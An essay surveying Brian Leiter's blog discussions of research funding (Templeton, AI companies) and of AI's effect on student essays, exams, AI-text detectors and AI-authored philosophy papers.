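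In *On the Templeton Foundation*, Leiter noted that some projects the foundation funded, such as one at Notre Dame, had a fairly clear connection to religion, while others, such as Al Mele's research on free will at Florida State, did not. Then in 2010 the philosopher Bence Nanay asked him to find out what readers thought about accepting the money. In *Thoughts on Templeton Foundation Funding?*, Leiter wrote that the foundation was "undoubtedly" paying to muddy "certain intellectual waters", but that as far as he knew it had also supported substantial philosophy "without unsavory strings attached".

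Some of the 31 comments came from people who had received or helped distribute the money, and these commenters generally reported no pressure. One commenter, Clarke, had refereed proposals for Mele's project and joked that if there was an ideological filter, someone had forgotten to mention it. Leiter basically agreed, but replied that the ideology showed in what the foundation ultimately chose to fund. He also asked whether a project with the title "Free Will: Human and Divine" could be neutral about religion. A commenter who worked on the project answered that its name had since changed and that $2.8 million of its sub-grants would go to science. Theology would share about $600,000 with philosophical theory, so it would get less than 18% of the total.

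In the thread, Leiter described the worry that Templeton supports good philosophy only because the work seems hostile to naturalism or helpful to religion. When a reader objected, he explained that he had been stating the critics' objection, not his own.

Konrad Talmont-Kaminski, who worked on the cognitive science of religion, argued that funding affects researchers in ways they don't notice. He had decided not to apply to Templeton, although it was the best source of money in his area, and he pointed out that if people like him stay away, the field will tilt further towards those who don't mind taking its money. Ned Block replied that he and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau had won a Templeton grant to test whether conscious perception depends on "higher order" representations in the front of the brain or on sensory areas. Neither answer involves a soul, and Block couldn't see why the foundation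 would prefer one to the other.

The experiment Block describes makes his example persuasive. His impression that he was free of influence is weaker evidence, as he partly admitted. Ciurria (2025), asking whether donations affect philosophy, cites research in which doctors who received more gifts were more likely to believe that gifts don't influence behaviour. Ciurria also quotes research in which a meal worth less than $20 was enough to shift prescriptions towards the company that paid for it. But a drug company gains from each prescription, while Templeton had nothing obvious to gain from either possible result of Block's experiment, so the comparison with doctors works better when the funder has a stake in the answer.

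Mark Sheskin made a different objection, that Templeton was gaining respectability from the philosophers it funded. Biologists often refuse to debate creationists because an audience may conclude from the debate that there is something to argue about. Sheskin thought that good philosophers who took Templeton's money might similarly lend credibility to the idea that science and religion are compatible. Matthew Kramer answered that Templeton could just as easily become an ordinary grant-giver because it needed to keep serious scholars involved. Sheskin agreed that their involvement was already improving the foundation. Neither had evidence about which effect was larger, and Kramer said he was speculating.

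### From Templeton to the AI companies

By 2012 Leiter was describing Templeton's money as "more of a windfall" for philosophers with "some sort of vague religious angle", though he again made an exception for Mele (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Templeton uses its wealth to debase philosophy*, 2012). The following year he reposted a statement by Jason Stanley, then at Rutgers, who expected Templeton to produce "a huge number of papers and books" that took religion very seriously. Stanley would not take its money or speak at its conferences. Butterflies and Wheels' *Because of Templeton* shows that Leiter also posted a supporting comment from the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who thought Templeton wanted to keep "a seat at the table" for religion.

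More than 100 comments followed. Stanley told Inside Higher Ed that he would worry about any single donor with that much money. He worried most about young philosophers, who might feel they had to work on whatever the donor liked. Peter Godfrey-Smith, of the City University of New York, thought the money was already affecting philosophers' judgements about what deserves attention, because "the side of any issue that intersects with religious ideas is better funded". Gordon Knight, of Iowa State, welcomed the help for religious philosophers, who he estimated made up about 20% of the profession. Knight's reply is fair if the profession was neglecting good arguments for religion, but a grant can make a neglected view more visible whether or not the arguments for it are good.

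Leiter returned to the subject of donors in *Ideas for sale* (2017), where he linked to an article about private money in universities that he said raised "an important issue". Its author complained that big donors now want control over what happens inside the building as well as their name on it. One reader, whose programme at the University of New Orleans the author had criticised, accused the author of deliberate misrepresentation. Another, Christopher Morris, thought it reasonable for donors with unorthodox politics to give small sums and see what happens.

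Leiter was already writing about donors' influence in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. He posted then on "the pernicious influence of fossil fuel money on climate research", and the title also mentioned, in brackets, the role of outside money in philosophy. His comments on Templeton suggest he might have seen the Future Fund as a donor that could pay for serious work without dictating the results and still tilt the field by choosing what to support, though this is an inference from what he wrote about religion. In the remarks quoted here from his posts on FTX and effective altruism, he doesn't accuse MacAskill or anyone else of being compromised.

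*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* reports on a recent open letter that tries to address the problem by asking philosophy journals to make authors declare any ties to industry, as some journals already do. The worry is about AI companies, which the commentary compares with tobacco companies that paid for studies playing down the risks of smoking. An AI company may have a much larger stake in a philosopher's conclusions than Templeton had in Block's experiment, for example if the philosopher is writing about whether its products are safe.

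The request for disclosure is modest by the standards of other disciplines. Daily Nous' *Private Money in Political Philosophy* observes that philosophers seem to have no shared rules about declaring who funds them, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a research centre's donors help to choose its staff. Disclosure would have let readers see who was receiving money from the Future Fund and discount the work if they saw fit.

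It would do less about the effect that Godfrey-Smith described. Readers can't learn from a note on a published article which articles nobody wrote because no donor was interested. Philosophers would probably need more funders with different interests to counter that effect. Tim Maudlin of New York University, who defended Templeton in 2013 for supporting good work on the foundations of physics, said that he would like many foundations to pay for such research, but that only one was doing it.

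## AI and the student essay

Anyone who teaches undergraduates has to decide what to do about essays that a language model may have written. In *Moving from at-home writing assignments to in-class writing assignments* (December 2024), Leiter asked readers who teach undergraduates whether they had made the switch "because of concern about AI cheating". A friend on Facebook had talked about replacing take-home writing entirely with writing in class, and many others had answered that they had already done it.

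| Answer | After four hours | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 141 (45%) | 309 (47%) |
| No | 58 (19%) | 114 (17%) |
| Not yet, but thinking about it | 114 (36%) | 235 (36%) |
| Total | 313 | 658 |

Leiter called the results "stunning" because more than 80% of undergraduate teachers had changed their assignments or were thinking about it. He wondered whether it was time to "regulate the availability of AI", which he thought "destructively disruptive" to core educational functions.

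The 80% describes only the readers who voted. In a random sample of 658 undergraduate teachers, the margin of error would be about four points, and the true share who had switched would probably lie between 43% and 51%. But this was an opt-in poll, and that margin doesn't account for the possibility that teachers who had switched were more likely to vote. Suppose that only 300 of every 1,000 teachers had switched, and that 20% of them voted but only 10% of the others did. There would then be 60 yes votes out of 130, or 46%, which is almost exactly Leiter's result. Doubling the number of votes doesn't fix this, because the later voters came from the same readership as the earlier ones.

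The poll's three answers also didn't cover every case. One teacher had moved most lower-level exams into class but kept a take-home final, and wanted to answer "in part". Another had gone back to in-class work before Covid because of ordinary cheating, so AI didn't prompt the move. The poll does show that some 300 people said they had moved their writing assignments into class because of AI, about two years after ChatGPT appeared. It is weaker support for regulation, because Leiter didn't say what he would restrict and the teachers who voted yes had found a remedy that needs no new law.

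Other counts have different weaknesses. In spring 2023, Daily Nous' *Students Submitting AI-Authored Papers* asked teachers how many of their students had cheated with an LLM. A reader pointed out that teachers who allowed ChatGPT would answer zero, as would teachers whose students obeyed a ban. *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?* (Rowsell 2026) cites a report by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, which found that 94% of students used AI to help with assessed work. That figure includes uses that aren't cheating, such as asking a chatbot to explain Kant.

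Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* came closer to measuring how much student writing came from AI. He sampled about 50 of his own students' written responses per term and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 6% as wholly or partly AI-written in spring 2023, 42% in autumn 2025 and 6% again in spring 2026. With so few responses, the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the rise is still too large to be due to chance in the sampling. Another teacher's students might behave quite differently.

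### Sagar's argument

Leiter gave take-home essay exams in his jurisprudence classes for thirty years, but by April 2026 colleagues had convinced him that this was too risky. His students now write for four hours in class without internet access. He mentioned the change in *AI will destroy universities*, below an excerpt from an essay whose conclusion he called "not implausible".

The essay is by Paul Sagar (2026), a political theorist at King's College London, who calls the threat from LLMs "existential". In writing about AI that word often refers to human extinction, but here it means a threat to the survival of universities. His case for changing how they assess students goes roughly like this:

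1. Students learn to think by struggling with difficult texts and writing about them.
2. LLMs let them skip the struggle, by summarising the reading and writing the essay.
3. Many students will skip it, because they are young, in debt and mainly want a qualification that leads to a job.
4. Teachers can't reliably catch them.
5. So universities must have students do much more of their writing under supervision, with pen and paper.

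Leiter himself accepts something like the first step. When a philosopher suggested that LLMs might shorten the PhD, Leiter (2026) replied in *LLMs and graduate education in philosophy* that they might help students find literature, but that students doing a survey are also meant to read the work and understand it unaided.

André Hampshire, a reader of the Sagar post, attacked this step, arguing that people can think clearly but write badly, or write competently without much understanding. He concluded that LLMs threaten only the unsupervised essay, which was never a good measure of thought. Another reader asked whether an AI had written his comment, and Hampshire answered that this was a judgement about style, not an argument.

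Sagar's first step is about what students learn by writing essays, so it can stand even if Hampshire is right that essays measure thought badly. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, a 2025 forum by Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, Narayanan notes that arithmetic is an essential skill in primary school but an incidental one in a calculus course, where students may as well use calculators. In a philosophy course, working out an argument in prose is much closer to the essential skill. Another of Leiter's readers compared LLMs to e-scooters in a gym class.

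The objection that only one kind of assessment is in danger is a sound reply to the excerpt, since universities will survive if exams can replace essays. But Leiter's excerpt leaves out most of what Sagar means by "existential". British universities depend on student fees, which have lost about 30% of their real value, and larger universities are already taking students from smaller ones. If employers use LLMs in place of graduate trainees, fewer people will take on £50,000 of debt for a degree, and universities that are short of money may close.

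That is a forecast about jobs, and Sagar, who says he is no economist, supports it only with "emerging signs". Supervised exams would do little to help, since even an honestly earned degree is a poor investment if nobody hires graduates. Charles Pigden, another reader, was more hopeful. He thought graduates of universities that publicly stopped AI cheating would be in greater demand, because employers would know they had the skills their degrees certified.

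### What exams cost

The readers' best objection to step five is that a timed exam can't do everything an essay does. One reader had always given handwritten exams to make sure students did the reading, but thought they learned to do philosophy by composing and revising an original essay. Another, in the 2024 thread, pointed out that a six-to-eight-page essay runs to 2,000 words or more and asked how many class periods it would take to write one. According to *Corey Robin on the End of the Take-Home Essay* (2023), the political theorist Corey Robin gave up take-home essays after 30 years of teaching but dreaded the decision, partly because the change would use up class time.

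Leiter's own change avoids most of this loss. He replaced one exam with another, so his students lose some time to reflect but don't lose a long cycle of drafts. Students lose much more when a teacher replaces a term paper with a four-hour exam.

Some teachers have found ways to keep the essay. Claudio, who teaches at Edinburgh, uses three-hour written exams for courses of more than 250 students. In seminars of fewer than 25, he gives half the marks for a short paper and half for a 25- to 30-minute oral exam on its arguments. He now prefers this to the take-home exam. Pigden keeps take-home essays but puts 50% of the grade on a final exam. The exam questions differ from the essay prompts, and at least one covers a topic the student hasn't written about, so a student who submitted a chatbot's essay gains little from memorising it.

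These arrangements need staff and rooms. A lecturer at a British law school told Leiter's readers that an exam for 100 students takes about ten rooms, because some students are entitled to extra time or a private space. The lecturer's university had also been reluctant to pay £15,000 to £30,000 a year for software that locks down laptops. The "AI Lead" at Sagar's university told the department that returning to mostly exam-based assessment was not an option, and advised staff to be so inspiring that students wouldn't want to cheat.

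Fully online courses are harder still. A reader who teaches them wrote that American state and community colleges compete for students who prefer to stay at home, so a college that insists on supervised exams may lose students to one that doesn't. All the colleges might be better off if they acted together, but none wants to go first. The reader holds oral exams over Zoom, which is difficult with large numbers of students. Sagar's remedy may be unavailable for these courses, and it is reasonable to call the problem "existential" for a programme whose teachers can't tell who did the work.

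Another reader, who uses Google's Gemini to study mathematics and coding, praised LLMs as tutors for "those rare students who *want* to learn". Such tutoring is compatible with all five of Sagar's steps. Supervised exams may even encourage it, since students who will have to write alone have a reason to ask a chatbot for explanations beforehand and little reason to ask it for an essay.

### Whether detectors work

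Sagar writes that detection software is "of no help", because it flags human writing as AI and misses writing that is AI. He doesn't trust his own ability to tell the difference either. Teachers who are confident that they can spot AI writing may have noticed only the bad examples.

His view of the software was fair in 2023. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* describes a much-cited paper from that year that tested 14 detectors and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Pangram wasn't among them, and the evidence for it is much better. In *AI cheating and pangram redux* (2026), Leiter posted a letter from Stefan Sciaraffa, a philosopher at McMaster University, who had tried Pangram on hundreds of student essays from 2022 and earlier. It flagged none of them but did flag recent ones. Sciaraffa wondered whether Pangram was reading the date on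 each file. Readers thought this unlikely, and one suggested pasting an old essay into a new file to find out.

Reagle also found no false positives among 278 responses written before ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group, found none among 495 human-written passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which is still low. Sagar's claim about false accusations is therefore out of date for at least one detector.

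Tests on human writing can't show how many AI-written essays go undetected. A reader of the Pangram thread argued that a useful detector must accuse few innocent people, catch enough cheats, and keep catching them once students have a reason to evade it, and thought it "practically impossible" to do all three. That may be too pessimistic, but the third condition is difficult to meet, and the University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that detectors' effectiveness can change within a semester as new models come out.

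Even if a detector has a very low error rate, a large share of the students it accuses can be innocent when few essays are AI-written. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays and catches 90% of AI-written ones. If 200 essays out of 1,000 are AI-written, it will flag 180 of those and 4 honest ones. If only 10 are AI-written, it will flag 9 of those and about 5 honest ones, so roughly a third of the accused will be innocent.

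The University of Chicago, where Leiter teaches, is cautious about AI detectors. Its *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* cites research there that found Pangram more reliable than other detectors, but notes that some instructors avoid all of them because of surveillance, false positives and possible bias against non-native speakers. Instructors can try Pangram on their students' work through a University of Chicago study, but are told not to use the results as evidence against anyone.

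Leiter has been less cautious about professors. In September 2026 he excerpted Julian Nyarko's Pangram survey of top law reviews, which found signs of AI writing in 9 of 273 articles from 2025 and 25 of 165 from 2026. Pangram rated one article 64.6% AI-written. In *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)*, Leiter (2026) commented that this article's author should lose tenure or, if untenured, be fired, while those who used AI only for their abstracts were merely lazy. A law school would surely want to see drafts and hear from the author before firing anyone because of a Pangram score.

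### How the models have changed since 2024

Many of the teachers who commented on the 2024 poll were still assigning essays because they thought LLMs wrote bad ones. A business ethics teacher said current models couldn't competently explain how Milton Friedman's shareholder theory differs from R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder theory. Another teacher thought chatbots were "very bad" at reconstructing and assessing an argument from a set text. A third asked students to write about films they had watched together, and caught cheats whose essays described scenes ChatGPT had invented, including a wedding scene in *Late Spring*, which doesn't show the wedding.

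Models have improved enough to make the first two judgements out of date. In *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026), Leiter excerpted an article by Greco, whom AI companies had been paying to find their models' mistakes. Greco reported that finding one now takes hours of expert work. He asked a leading model whether a functionalist theory of mind, which defines mental states by what they do, is hard to combine with the argument that the world had a designer. It answered better than he would expect his graduate students to. One reader disagreed because Claude's arguments had failed under questioning, but that reader had tested only the free version. Another wrote that the paid version could process research papers and several books' worth of material, so requiring quotations from the set text no longer offers much protection.

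The teacher who used films had expected this, writing that AI would get better at describing scenes and giving accurate citations. An assignment that relies on something LLMs can't do has to change once they can, but a supervised exam doesn't depend on their weaknesses.

Leiter inserted a "[sic]" where Greco said that a model has to "reason" its way to an answer. He explained that LLMs only "mimic reasoning", though "apparently they're getting very good at it!" He gave no argument for the distinction. The distinction might matter a great deal to whether machines have minds, but it doesn't help someone marking essays, because a good imitation of reasoning can earn the same grade as reasoning.

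### Philosophers who use AI

Leiter's other AI posts are mostly links. One from February 2026 links to a discussion on the "Explaining AI" podcast, based on a paper by two philosophers. Leiter's only comment is that the paper is forthcoming. No post was found in which he says whether he thinks AI could cause a global catastrophe.

An analysis by Charles Lassiter found that more than 20% of philosophy job ads mention AI. In response, Leiter (2026), in *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge*, predicted "a lot of weak appointments", because few philosophers have real expertise in the area. Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, replied that almost nobody has the full range of expertise and that the work still needs doing. Both could be right if departments hire people who are weak now and learn on the job.

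In August 2026 the question of authorship arose in philosophy journals. Goldstein explained in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he had supplied a thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, while Claude wrote most of the paper. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published it. The journal then banned AI-authored content, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

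That month Leiter (2026) posted a statement by the philosopher Dan Kaufman in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, and later moved the post back to the top of the blog because he found the discussion "lively and interesting". Kaufman argues that philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia and will never accumulate a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is closer to literature, so it matters whose ideas and voice a paper contains.

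One reader answered that this was a selection effect, because people stop counting questions as philosophy once they make enough progress on them, as happened with the question of whether matter is made of atoms. Another, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy does accumulate results of a kind, in that philosophers learn which arguments fail and why, and that AI should be very good at finding more such results.

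If they are right, Kaufman's argument against using AI in research is weakened, but the case against letting it write a student's essay is unaffected. Another reader argued that even if philosophy aims at truths, philosophers themselves may benefit from working something out, and that this benefit could outweigh the time an LLM saves. The point applies best to students, because an undergraduate essay on free will seldom adds anything to what philosophers know and mainly benefits the person who writes it.
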